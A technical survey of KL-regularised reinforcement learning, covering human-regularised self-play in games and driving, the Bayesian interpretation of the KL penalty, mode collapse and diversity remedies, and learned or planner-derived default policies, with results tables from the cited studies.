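Researchers often train agents for games and traffic by self-play, in which copies of one policy play all the roles. If self-play converges, it reaches an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing alone. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy does not lose on average against any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate, even with unlimited computing power. There can be any number of conventions for cooperating, and people use only a few of them. For example, agents that invented a language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

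Choosing a side of the road shows how a penalty helps. Suppose two drivers who meet earn 1 if they follow the same convention and 0 if they do not. Always keeping left and always keeping right both earn 1 in self-play. Now suppose 99% of people keep right, and the reference policy matches the whole population's behaviour. Always keeping left has a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6 nats, from the reference policy, while always keeping right has one of about 0.01 nats. The penalised scores are 1 − 4.6β and 1 − 0.01β, so keeping right scores higher for any positive β.

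Training also has to reach that convention, which is harder when β is small. If half the drivers start on each side, both sides earn the same reward and the penalty moves everyone to the right. If chance has put 60% of them on the left, driving left earns 0.2 more, and the penalty reverses the trend only if β is above about 0.04. Once everyone keeps left, a driver who switches to the right loses a reward of 1 and reduces the penalty by 4.6β, which is worthwhile only if β is above about 0.22. If drivers can choose between the sides at random, the left-hand convention breaks down when β is above about 0.12. A weak penalty is therefore most effective before a convention has formed.

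In a similar experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018, *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*) had ten agents move around a grid, earning 1 for each goal they reached and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. Over 20 training runs, some populations learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent from one kind did badly among agents from the other. They then added an imitation term, which rewarded the agents for giving high probability to actions observed in the population that the new agent would join. Twenty observed actions, two per agent, were enough to select that population's convention, although far too few to learn to drive by imitation alone.

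The same method found a convention that self-play missed. In a hunting game, two agents could each collect plants worth 1, or step on a stag together for 5 each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt, because hunting gives no reward unless the partner hunts too. Agents that also saw examples of hunting often learned it, and got more reward than pairs trained together by self-play.

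Lerer and Peysakhovich also warn that forcing agents to match the data can create new equilibria. Suppose five agents choose A or B and each earns the number of others who made the same choice. The only stable conventions are everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B. But if one agent must always choose A, it also becomes stable for the other four to choose B. Reducing the imitation weight to zero during training rules this out, though a constant weight did not cause this problem in their experiments.

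### piKL in chess, Go and Diplomacy

With piKL, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, brought the KL penalty into the search that a game-playing program does before each move. Their reference policy was a network trained to predict human moves. In chess and Go they used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out lines of play and repeatedly picks the move a with the highest value of

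Q(a) + c · π_ref(a) · √N / (N(a) + 1)

where N(a) counts how often the search has tried the move and N is the total for all moves. The second term favours moves that people like, and shrinks as the search tries them. The final policy plays each move in proportion to its count. Earlier work had shown that this procedure approximately maximises Q minus a forward KL penalty, with the constant c setting the penalty's strength. Programmers had mostly tuned c for strength, whereas Jacob and colleagues also measured how often the program's top choice matched the human's:

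| Human moves matched (%) | Reference alone | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, players rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Chess, about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| Chess, about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go, professionals | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

A moderate amount of search makes the program more like people, and too much makes it less like them. The best setting gives search more influence for stronger players, which fits the idea that they plan further ahead. Many settings also make the program stronger, and with some it wins more than 90% of games against the reference policy while predicting people better.

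Diplomacy needs a different search because seven players write their orders at the same time. They compete for 34 supply centres and almost always need help from rivals to win. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they can signal only through their moves. The piKL search considers up to 30 likely actions for each player and repeatedly updates every player's policy against the others' sampled actions. With more iterations, each update gets closer to the tilted policy. An action's value is its average result against the other players' actions sampled so far, so each player's reward depends on policies that the search is also changing.

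Jacob and colleagues tested piKL against six copies of the reference policy. At β = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the reference did and scored 1.4 times as much. At β = 0.001, it beat search with no penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy. Its advantage was smaller in a mixed pool of eight agents, where piKL earned 32.9% of the points and search with no penalty earned 31.3%, with standard errors of 0.7. The reference policy alone earned 7.9%.

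The tree search uses the forward divergence and the Diplomacy search uses the reverse, but Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form critical.

### A Diplomacy tournament against people

Bakhtin and colleagues combined this search with self-play training to produce an agent called Diplodocus. They replaced the single penalty weight β with a range of weights, to represent players who depart from typical human play by different amounts. During a game, the search draws each player's β from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. After the first turn, however, Diplodocus chooses its own action with β = 0.0001.

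At that weight, an action that people choose once in a thousand times carries a penalty of only 0.0007 for Diplodocus, on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.69. Diplodocus itself is therefore almost free to depart from human play. It uses closeness mainly to predict what the other players will do, and to learn how positions turn out when those players act like people. This differs from finding the best reply to an imitation of people, because imitation policies make blunders that real players usually avoid.

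In the tournament, 62 people played 200 games, each with six humans and one unidentified program. An average player would score 14.3%.

| | Average score (%) | Rank among 43 | Use of human data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | 27 ± 4 | 1 | KL penalty, larger weights in training |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26 ± 4 | 3 | KL penalty, wider range of weights |
| BRBot | 23 ± 4 | 6 | Best reply to an imitation policy |
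| DORA | 13 ± 3 | 32 | None |

The ranking covers players with at least five games and adjusts for opponents and starting positions. DORA's method had already produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, so its poor result with seven players fits the argument about conventions. The evidence on the penalty itself is less certain, because each program played only 50 games and the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is within the error margins. In a larger test against other programs, the gap was clear. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 28–29% and BRBot scored 18%, each with an error margin of about one point.

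An agent that started from the imitation policy but trained without a penalty still moved away from human play, and it scored 15% in the test against programs.

### Driving among recorded people

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) applied the idea to simulated traffic in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. Besides the choice of side, they point to a subtler problem with self-play. When every car is driven by a copy of the same policy, the cars can pass much closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow.

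Their reference policy came from 30 minutes of recorded driving. Every simulated car earned 1 for reaching its destination and nothing otherwise, and the designers left out rules of the road so that these would have to come from the human data. Training used a forward KL penalty and 200 traffic scenes. In 10,000 new scenes, they let the policy drive every car, and then let it drive one car among replays of human drivers:

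| | Goals reached, copies (%) | Collisions, copies (%) | Goals reached, human replays (%) | Collisions, human replays (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 49.2 | 14.1 | 44.0 | 14.4 |
| Self-play only | 85.7 | 8.9 | 67.4 | 27.3 |
| Self-play with penalty | 86.7 | 6.4 | 76.3 | 14.7 |

The two self-play policies look almost equally good when they drive among copies of themselves, but the one trained without a penalty collides nearly twice as often among replayed human drivers. A policy trained only by imitation collides about as rarely as the penalised policy but reaches far fewer destinations, partly because it often leaves the road.

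The 2024 policies learned from about 140 million simulated steps. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and varied the amount of human data. Without human data, the policy caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes with replayed humans. Ten minutes of data lowered this to 1.4% and 30 minutes to 0.7%, while 30 hours brought no further improvement. The share of collisions at more than 15 miles per hour also fell, from 23% to 2%.

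Ten minutes of data was too little in other ways. Although the policy caused fewer collisions, the total collision rate, including collisions caused by other cars, rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. Replayed cars follow their recorded paths without reacting to other cars, so they can hit a slower car from behind. This also makes them an imperfect substitute for human drivers.

A larger reference model can give more detailed guidance. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with 65,000 parameters and only a local view, using a reference driving model with about 3.2 million parameters and a view of the whole scene. On a benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recordings, plain self-play scored 0.710, the 2024 method 0.716 and the new policy 0.741. The reference model scored 0.766 but ran about ten times slower than the new policy.

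Chang and colleagues also tested a simpler way to reward human-like driving, which is to add log π_ref(a) to the reward for each action. The reverse KL divergence contains this term too, but it also rewards randomness:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log π_ref(a) ] + entropy of π

Without the entropy term, a policy looks most human by always taking the most common action, but real traffic is more varied than that. Adding only the likelihood term gave a realism score of 0.69, about the same as the 0.70 for plain self-play, while the KL penalty raised it to 0.73.

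### Human mistakes and the limit on skill

A human reference also contains human mistakes, and staying close to it might stop a policy from becoming much better than people. The tilted policy gives a limit on this loss. Its penalised score is at least as high as that of a policy that always takes the best action a*, and its expected reward is at least as high as its penalised score. It follows that

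r(a*) − E[r] ≤ β · log( 1/π_ref(a*) )

If people play the best move once in a thousand times, the loss is at most 6.9β, or about 0.07 when β = 0.01 and rewards are between 0 and 1. But if people never play the move, the reverse penalty rules it out at every β. Programs trained without human data are already superhuman at chess and Go, so closeness to people is of little use there to a designer who only wants to win.

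Under the penalty, the policy also reduces mistakes that lose a lot of reward more than mistakes that lose little. Suppose recorded drivers leave the road 12% of the time, and leaving it lowers reward by 1. The tilted policy leaves the road 4.8% of the time at β = 1 and 0.25% at β = 0.25. A bad habit that doesn't lower reward stays as common as in the reference policy. Cornelisse and Vinitsky saw both correction and copying. Replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time. The penalised policies reduced this to 2–4%, but the rate rose as the weight on closeness increased.

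The closeness penalty had little effect on the 2026 driving policy's task success. With 30 minutes of data, the policy completed 96.8% of scenes among replayed humans, compared with 96.7% without the penalty. It took longer, averaging 64 steps instead of 38, and left the road in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. Cornelisse and colleagues consider the slower driving an improvement because people try to arrive on time rather than as fast as possible.

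In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) cloned human play from more than 100,000 two-player games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They then improved the clones through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the cloned policy. With two players, the average score rose by 3 to 4 points out of 25, while the share of human moves predicted correctly fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. With three players, the clones had scored zero in most games, and self-play raised the average score by about 14 to 16 points.

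An imitation policy can also be weaker than the people it imitates, and making it stronger then makes it act more like them. *Matilda*, a chess system by Carlson (2026), starts from a frozen model of human play and learns corrections from a chess engine's search. For players rated above 3000, this raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 60.1% to 66.1%. Comparisons with and without search showed that the gain came from the engine's calculations, not from additional data.

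A policy meant to act like people should sometimes copy their mistakes. A traffic simulator full of perfect drivers would be a poor test for a self-driving car, and a practice opponent for a chess beginner should blunder as beginners do. But some apparent mistakes in recordings come from the sensors, not the people. Chang and colleagues found that when sensor noise made recorded cars appear to collide or leave the road, simulated cars that did the same scored higher on the realism benchmark.

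### Fitting in without copying people

Designers can instead write human norms into the reward. GIGAFLOW, a 2025 driving system that learned by self-play without human driving data, needed nine separately tuned reward terms, according to Cornelisse and colleagues. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without human demonstrations and gives each type its own rewards. But a policy may exploit whatever the designers did not specify well. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), policies trained for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, almost always turned from the correct lane, but ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other cars to cooperate.

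Hanabi provides the strongest evidence against relying on a human reference. The approach works there when data is plentiful. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports two large experiments in which an agent that used a human reference in both training and search did better with human partners than an ordinary best reply to an imitation policy. Dizdarević and colleagues then limited the training data to 1,858 two-player games and used their own human-like agents as test partners. Penalised self-play scored 12.76 out of 25, while off-belief learning, which is designed for unfamiliar partners and uses no human data, scored 21.04.

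The penalised agent nevertheless predicted human moves better than the off-belief agent did. Plain imitation predicted them best but scored only 2.12, so an agent can resemble people move by move and still be a bad partner. Thirty minutes of data may be enough for driving because the agent can learn most of the task from the reward and needs the data only to rule out strange ways of doing it. A Hanabi player has to learn what many hints mean, and a small dataset omits many of them.

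## The reference policy as a prior, fixed or learned

A designer may have good reason to want a car that drives like a person, but hardly anyone wants a chatbot to resemble its earlier checkpoint for its own sake. Korbak and colleagues argue that training a language model with a KL penalty has only one objective. On their account, the reference policy is a prior, a distribution over the texts that were plausible before anyone considered the reward, and the reward is evidence about which texts are wanted. Training should produce the posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule gives when it combines the two.

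### The penalised objective as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule needs the probability of the evidence given each answer. Let O be the event that an answer counts as optimal, and let its probability rise exponentially with reward, where r_max is the highest reward available:

P(O|y) = exp( (r(y) − r_max) / β )

P(y|O) = π_ref(y) · P(O|y) / P(O) = π_tilt(y)

J(π) = r_max + β · log P(O) − β · KL(π‖P(y|O))

The second line is Bayes' rule, which gives the tilted policy. The third line is the penalised objective in this notation, so maximising reward minus penalty is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the posterior. Statisticians call this kind of fitting variational inference. Subtracting r_max from J and then dividing by β gives the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds log P(O).

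In the running example at β = 1, answers A, B and C count as optimal with probabilities of 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 gives 0.095, 0.092 and 0.050. Dividing by their sum gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, which are the tilted policy's probabilities. Without the penalty, reward maximisation has no prior to update.

On the Bayesian reading, the penalty weight β sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence. A one-unit advantage in reward multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 therefore has the same effect as treating each reward as four independent observations that agree. A designer who regards closeness as a goal would choose β by deciding how much reward to give up for each nat of closeness. On the Bayesian reading, the designer would choose it by deciding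 how far to trust the reward, so a second set of independent ratings would justify a lower β even if the designer valued closeness as much as before.

Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little practical guidance on such settings. They also mention that it had yet to explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues in 2022, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The tilted policy explains part of this. If the rewards of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the expected reward by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ · √(2 · KL). But the formula describes exact optima for different values of β, and a training run need not pass through them.

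### Choosing a target and reaching it

The Bayesian account separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. Reinforcement learning and rejection sampling are two such methods. Rejection sampling can sample from the tilted policy at β = 1 without any training, by drawing answers from the reference policy and keeping each with probability P(O|y). C is then always kept, B 37% of the time and A 14%. About a quarter of the draws are kept, and they follow the tilted policy exactly. At β = 0.25 only about one draw in eighteen is kept, which illustrates why training a network often takes less compute than filtering its outputs.

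The separation also distinguishes failures caused by a wrong target from failures where training never reached the target. Changing the algorithm can help only with the second kind.

Some targets are not exponential tilts of the reference policy. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse but may otherwise talk as before. The natural target removes every text that contains a curse and rescales the remaining probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* treats the same kind of target, the reference policy filtered to valid answers, as the natural aim whenever rewards are 0 or 1, and points out that the usual objective cannot target it directly. The reverse KL divergence to the filtered policy is infinite for any model that gives an invalid answer any probability. At any positive β the tilted policy keeps some invalid answers, while at β = 0 every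 mixture of valid answers scores the same, so the objective no longer favours the reference policy's proportions. The forward KL divergence from the filtered policy to the model stays finite as long as the model gives every valid answer some probability.

Generative Distributional Control minimises a forward divergence of this kind. According to Korbak and colleagues, its results are comparable with those of the KL penalty, although its objective is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They argue that divergence minimisation must be responsible for the success of combining it with reward maximisation, because reward maximisation degenerates without it, while divergence minimisation works well without reinforcement learning. This argument supports choosing the target well, but it does not show that the reward is dispensable, because the target in both successful methods depends on what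 the designer prefers.

Korbak and colleagues also hold that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would not justify a model that produced only the single best text. Treating the reference policy as a prior belief cannot explain this on its own, since a perfect reward leaves no uncertainty about which text is best. Their other reasons are that a model that keeps a full distribution can indicate how uncertain it is, and that in tasks such as translation the most likely single output is often poor. These reasons for wanting a spread of answers bring back something close to a second objective, with the reference policy describing the desired spread.

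### Control as inference

The Bayesian account is part of a framework, control as inference, which treats whole sequences of states and actions as the unknown and conditions them on success. DiME's policy-improvement step also comes from it. The match with Bayes' rule is exact when a model writes a text by itself, because nothing outside the policy affects the result, but it no longer holds if the environment adds randomness.

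Suppose the reference policy chooses two actions equally often. One always earns 0.5. The other earns 5 once in a hundred times and otherwise nothing, an average of 0.05. With β = 1, conditioning on success would select the gamble 60% of the time, because exp(5) is about 148, which outweighs the low probability of winning. But conditioning also raises the probability that the gamble pays off, which no policy can do. The penalised objective leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged and compares average rewards, so its optimum gambles only 39% of the time. In a random environment, this optimum is therefore a constrained approximation to the posterior, and a better guide to action than the exact posterior.

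### Why the target can lack variety

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with keeping the fluency and diversity of the original model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings the target itself has little variety, so that even perfect training would lose it. Their analysis compares two answers under the tilted policy:

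log( π_tilt(y₁) / π_tilt(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

If both answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and β drops out, so the optimum keeps their ratio under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy solves a mathematics problem by a familiar method 15% of the time and by an unusual method 1% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. As β falls towards zero, the wrong answers disappear and the shares of the two methods approach 94% and 6%. Better exploration would not change this ratio, because it is a property of the optimum.

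Unequal rewards cause the opposite problem. With β = 0.001, a value in common use, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^100, a number with 44 digits, so the target contains practically nothing except the top-scoring answers. Between these cases, there is one β at which a better but rarer answer draws level with a more familiar one:

β = ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ) / ( log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) )

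In the running example, B and C are equally likely when β is 1/log 5, or about 0.62. B is more likely at higher values and C at lower ones. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with two clusters of good answers. The formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the preferred cluster changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

Switching from a reverse to a forward KL penalty does not even out the probabilities of equally rewarded answers, because the optimum still keeps the reference policy's ratio between them. The usual contrast between mode-seeking and mode-covering divergences comes from fitting a restricted distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a target with several peaks. A flexible model can match all the peaks under either divergence, so the shape of the target matters more. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is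 Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), adds that the loss of diversity occurs whichever algorithm optimises the policy.

A Bayesian can accept this mathematics without accepting that the method is defective. If the evidence does not distinguish two answers, an update should leave their odds alone, so a fifteen-to-one imbalance that existed before training is not a collapse caused by training. GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and a faithful prior may not meet that requirement. Their case is stronger when β is small, but even then a Bayesian would object to the setting rather than the method, because no human rating is reliable enough for a difference of 0.1 to justify odds of e^100.

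*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the expected-return objective itself, and proposes inverse probability scaling as the remedy.

### Rescaling the rewards of good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called MARA, for Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation. The designer sets a threshold τ for a good answer. In each batch of sampled answers, the algorithm finds the good answer z that the reference policy makes most likely. It then replaces the reward of every good answer y with

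r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

and leaves the other rewards unchanged. The added term exactly cancels the reference policy's preference among good answers, so they all have the same probability in the new target. For the mathematics problem with β = 0.1, the familiar method keeps its reward of 1 and the unusual one receives 1.27. With β = 0.001 the unusual method would need only 1.003.

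The method also ignores differences in reward above the threshold. In the running example with τ = 1 and β = 0.25, B and C each get a probability of 0.49, and the expected reward is 1.46, compared with 1.91 for the ordinary tilted policy. Accepting this lower expected reward makes sense only if B is good enough.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a 3-billion-parameter language model, which received a reward of 1 for answering either "1" or "2" in the right format. Under the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs converged on a single answer, usually "1", which the original model was already more likely to give. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers about equally often and still learned the format. The exact optimum of the ordinary objective would have kept the original ratio between the answers, so training must have added to the imbalance. MARA counteracts that as well as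 changing the target.

In a second test, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended chat requests. GRPO and RLOO are standard algorithms, and MARA changes only the rewards in an algorithm of the RLOO type:

| | Training reward | Reward from a second model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
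| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward version of MARA produced the most kinds of answer, though the standard errors for that measure are about 0.25. None of the trained models matched the semantic diversity of the original. In drug design, where the reference policy is a model that writes chemically valid molecules, MARA found 4–12% more unique high-scoring molecules than a leading method with the same number of evaluations, but broader measures of molecular diversity hardly changed.

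MARA's exact target would mostly produce oddly worded text. It gives equal probability to every answer that passes the threshold, including correct answers in wording that the reference policy would almost never use, and there are far more odd wordings than ordinary ones. Training samples from the current policy and stops well before reaching this target. But a designer who relies on the reference policy for fluent text still needs some of that policy's preference among passing answers, which MARA cancels.

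### A contrast from self-distillation

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) argue that training should ideally leave the ratio between correct answers unchanged, and show in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that self-distillation, another popular training method, does not meet this ideal. In self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a correct answer along with the question, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities token by token. This gives the student much more detailed feedback than a single reward at the end.

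The optimum is again the reference policy multiplied by an exponential, but the exponent measures how much more likely an answer becomes after the model reads a correct demonstration. Each demonstration makes answers that resemble it more likely, and more of the demonstrations use the common method. Suppose one correct method is three times as likely as another, and that reading a demonstration doubles the odds of the method it uses. Three-quarters of the demonstrations then double the odds of the common method and one-quarter halve them, which on average multiplies the odds by √2, from 3 to 4.2. A second round that started from the new model would raise them to 6.5. With a 0/1 reward, the exact reinforcement-learning optimum would keep them at 3.

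In a toy problem with two equally rewarded groups of actions, GRPO with any positive KL penalty kept both groups, while self-distillation kept only one at every penalty weight. Nicolicioiu and colleagues then compared the methods on four sets of science questions. The table gives the average percentage of questions that each model answered correctly on one try, and the percentage with at least one correct answer in sixteen tries:

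| | Qwen3-8B, one try | Qwen3-8B, sixteen tries | Olmo-3-7B, one try | Olmo-3-7B, sixteen tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Self-distillation, one demonstration | 72.7 | 78.7 | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 73.4 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 75.3 |

Self-distillation did at least as well on the first try, but further tries added less, and this held throughout training. On a path-finding task, the self-distilled models relied on the easy routes and failed on new graphs that required the harder ones. Demonstrations from outside models did not help, however varied they were. Adding an explicit reward for variety to GRPO increased the number of different routes.

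The experiments also cast doubt on the common practice of measuring variety by randomness from token to token. A model can vary its wording a great deal while repeating one line of reasoning. On the science questions, the self-distilled models were more random by this measure than those trained with GRPO, yet their sixteen attempts covered fewer solutions.

### Learning the reference with the policy

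All these results take the prior as given. In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) instead train a default policy π₀ alongside the main one and hide some information from it, such as the current task. The penalty at each step is

β · KL( π(a | state, task) ‖ π₀(a | state) )

Training alternates between two updates. One moves the main policy towards high-value actions while keeping it close to the default policy. The other uses supervised learning to train the default policy to predict the main policy's actions, averaged over the tasks.

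For example, a simulated robot at a junction can step left, step right or fall over. On half the tasks it should go left, and the main policy steps left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time. On the other half, these probabilities are reversed. The learned default steps left and right equally often and never falls. The main policy's divergence from this default is 0.37 nats on either task, compared with 0.77 nats from a uniform policy over the three actions. Staying upright, which the main policy does on every task, no longer adds to the penalty, so the remaining penalty comes from the choice of direction.

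The 0.37 nats are also the mutual information between the robot's action and its task, which measures how much the action reveals about the task. When the default is optimal, the average penalty equals β times this quantity. The objective therefore penalises using the hidden information and favours habits that work without it, a principle called the information bottleneck. Galashov and colleagues also compare the method with fitting a statistical model to data. Each task corresponds to an observation, the reward measures how well a behaviour explains it, the main policy is the posterior for that task and the default is the prior. This prior is estimated from experience on many tasks and changes as that experience grows.

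A default policy that also received the task could copy the main policy. The copy would lag a little behind during training, so the penalty would mainly limit how fast the main policy changes. A trust region has the same effect, as does resetting a language model's reference to a recent checkpoint. Hiding the task from the default policy prevents copying because no single distribution can match policies that act differently in the same state across tasks. Limiting the default policy's network, for instance by giving it no memory, can have a similar effect.

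### Which habits help

Galashov and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies, from a rolling ball with three degrees of freedom to a humanoid with 28. A default policy that received only the positions and movements of the body's joints greatly sped up learning for complex bodies when they were rewarded only for reaching a goal. It made little or no difference for simple bodies or on tasks that rewarded partial progress. The four-legged walker's policy diverged little from the default while the walker moved between targets, but the divergence rose sharply when the walker had to stop and turn.

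They also replaced the restricted default with an older copy of the main policy. This still beat standard training with an entropy bonus, but the restricted default did better, so the benefit did not come only from slower change. Switching the direction of the KL divergence made no significant difference.

A default policy can help even when it receives no input. In a set of three-dimensional games, Galashov and colleagues gave an agent 648 possible actions and trained a default that had the same action probabilities in every situation. The default learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%, and the agent outperformed one with a uniform default. The advantage disappeared with a small set of actions that people had chosen for these games, apparently because the default had learned what the designers had built into that set by hand.

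What information to hide from the default policy depends on the task. In their 2020 work on behaviour priors, Tirumala and colleagues trained a simulated ant to push a box to one target and then walk to another. Most policies learned to walk to the target but never discovered the reward for moving the box. The default that received information about the body and the box led to the fastest learning. When the researchers let the default policies act alone, the one with only body information wandered, the one with box information pushed the box, and the one with target information walked towards the targets. More specific habits in a prior help more on suitable tasks but suit fewer tasks. For example, a default that pushes boxes would be a handicap in a task that penalised touching them.

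Memory has a similar effect. Tirumala and colleagues had an agent visit targets in sequences, some much more common than others. A default network with memory learned the common sequences, while one without memory learned only to move between targets. Both sped up learning on a new task, and the one with memory helped more. The new task used a sequence that was likely in training, so the result shows the value of a prior that fits the task. The new policy also started from the default's weights, which may account for part of the gain.

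Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021) report in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that a fixed prior fitted to expert demonstrations can make learning slow and unstable and lead to worse final performance. The formula for the KL divergence between Gaussian policies suggests how a badly fitted prior could do this. It includes the squared distance between the two mean actions, divided by twice the prior's variance. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.01, a distance of 0.1 between the means adds 50 nats. When the prior is too confident in situations missing from the demonstrations, the penalty can therefore overwhelm the reward.

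### Hidden variables and reusable skills

A default policy that does not receive task information often has to represent several different actions. Tirumala and colleagues give the example of an agent that should go left or right depending on a light that the default policy cannot observe. If left is −1 and right is +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single Gaussian fitted to both is centred on 0, which is never a good action. The agent's policy then has a divergence of 2.3 nats from the default whichever way it goes. A default with one peak at each action reduces this to 0.7 nats.

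Tirumala, Noh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL*, obtain more flexible defaults by adding a hidden variable z, which acts as an abstract command. A high-level controller chooses z, and a low-level controller turns it into movements. Both the main policy and the default have this structure. The exact divergence between their actions is hard to compute, so training uses an upper limit that splits into two parts:

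KL(actions) ≤ KL(commands) + average KL(actions given the command)

The high-level controller receives the task, while the low-level controller mainly receives information about the body. The default's commands can be independent random numbers or depend on the previous command so that behaviour stays consistent over time. If the main policy and the default share a low-level controller, the second part of the penalty is zero. The objective then penalises only the information in the commands, which encourages the low-level controller to do as much as possible without them.

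Agents with this structure learned at least as fast as agents whose default had no hidden variables, and their advantage was larger on harder tasks. In one transfer test, an ant that had learned to push a box to one target had to learn to push it to any of three. The divergence between policy and default was 2.64 with the hierarchy and 11.35 without it, so the hierarchical default described the behaviour needed for the new task much better.

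Tirumala and colleagues also transferred the high-level controller from an ant with eight actuators to a four-legged body with twelve, and trained a new low-level controller. The task gave a reward only at the goal, but a penalty for departing from the old default commands gave feedback at every step. Reusing the high-level controller with this penalty worked better than training from scratch.

Reused skills can also be too rigid. An ant that had learned to walk to targets needed to jump to cross a gap, which a frozen low-level controller could not learn to do. Letting the controller move away from its default, with a KL penalty for doing so, was critical. With the penalty, the old skills are a starting point, and the controller can still learn new behavior when the added reward outweighs the penalty.

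### A planner as the prior

*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) takes the prior from a planner. It studies robots that use a learned model of the world to simulate many short sequences of actions. The planner averages the best sequences, giving more weight to those with higher estimated returns, and the robot carries out the first action before planning again. A policy network proposes some of the sequences and helps to estimate what happens beyond the planner's short horizon. If the network moves too far from the planner, these estimates become unreliable because they concern actions that the robot seldom takes.

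Serra-Gomez and colleagues therefore penalise the policy network for diverging from the planner. With a penalty weight of zero, their method reduces to an earlier system called TD-MPC2, which only maximises value. With an infinite weight it reduces to another, BMPC, which only imitates the planner. The planner's stored actions come from many stages of training and are partly out of date, so a separate network learns a smoothed version of them and serves as the prior. Average returns on two sets of simulated tasks were:

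| | Humanoid and dog tasks | HumanoidBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TD-MPC2 (no penalty) | 886 | 255 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 940 | 532 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 939 | 723 |
| Penalty weight 9 | 938 | 744 |
| BMPC (imitation only) | 936 | 590 |

On the first set, any amount of closeness to the planner works about equally well. The differences are larger on HumanoidBench, where the robots have 61 action dimensions, but the confidence intervals for the averages overlap widely. On one balancing task, a penalty weight of 9 gave a score of 690, while both earlier systems stayed below 100. The right weight varies between tasks, and Serra-Gomez and colleagues suggest learning it automatically.

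Fitting the prior to the planner's stored actions with forward KL divergence produced a broad prior that covered all of those actions, which helped the humanoid explore and learn to climb stairs. Reverse KL produced a narrower prior that suited balancing, where random movements are harmful.

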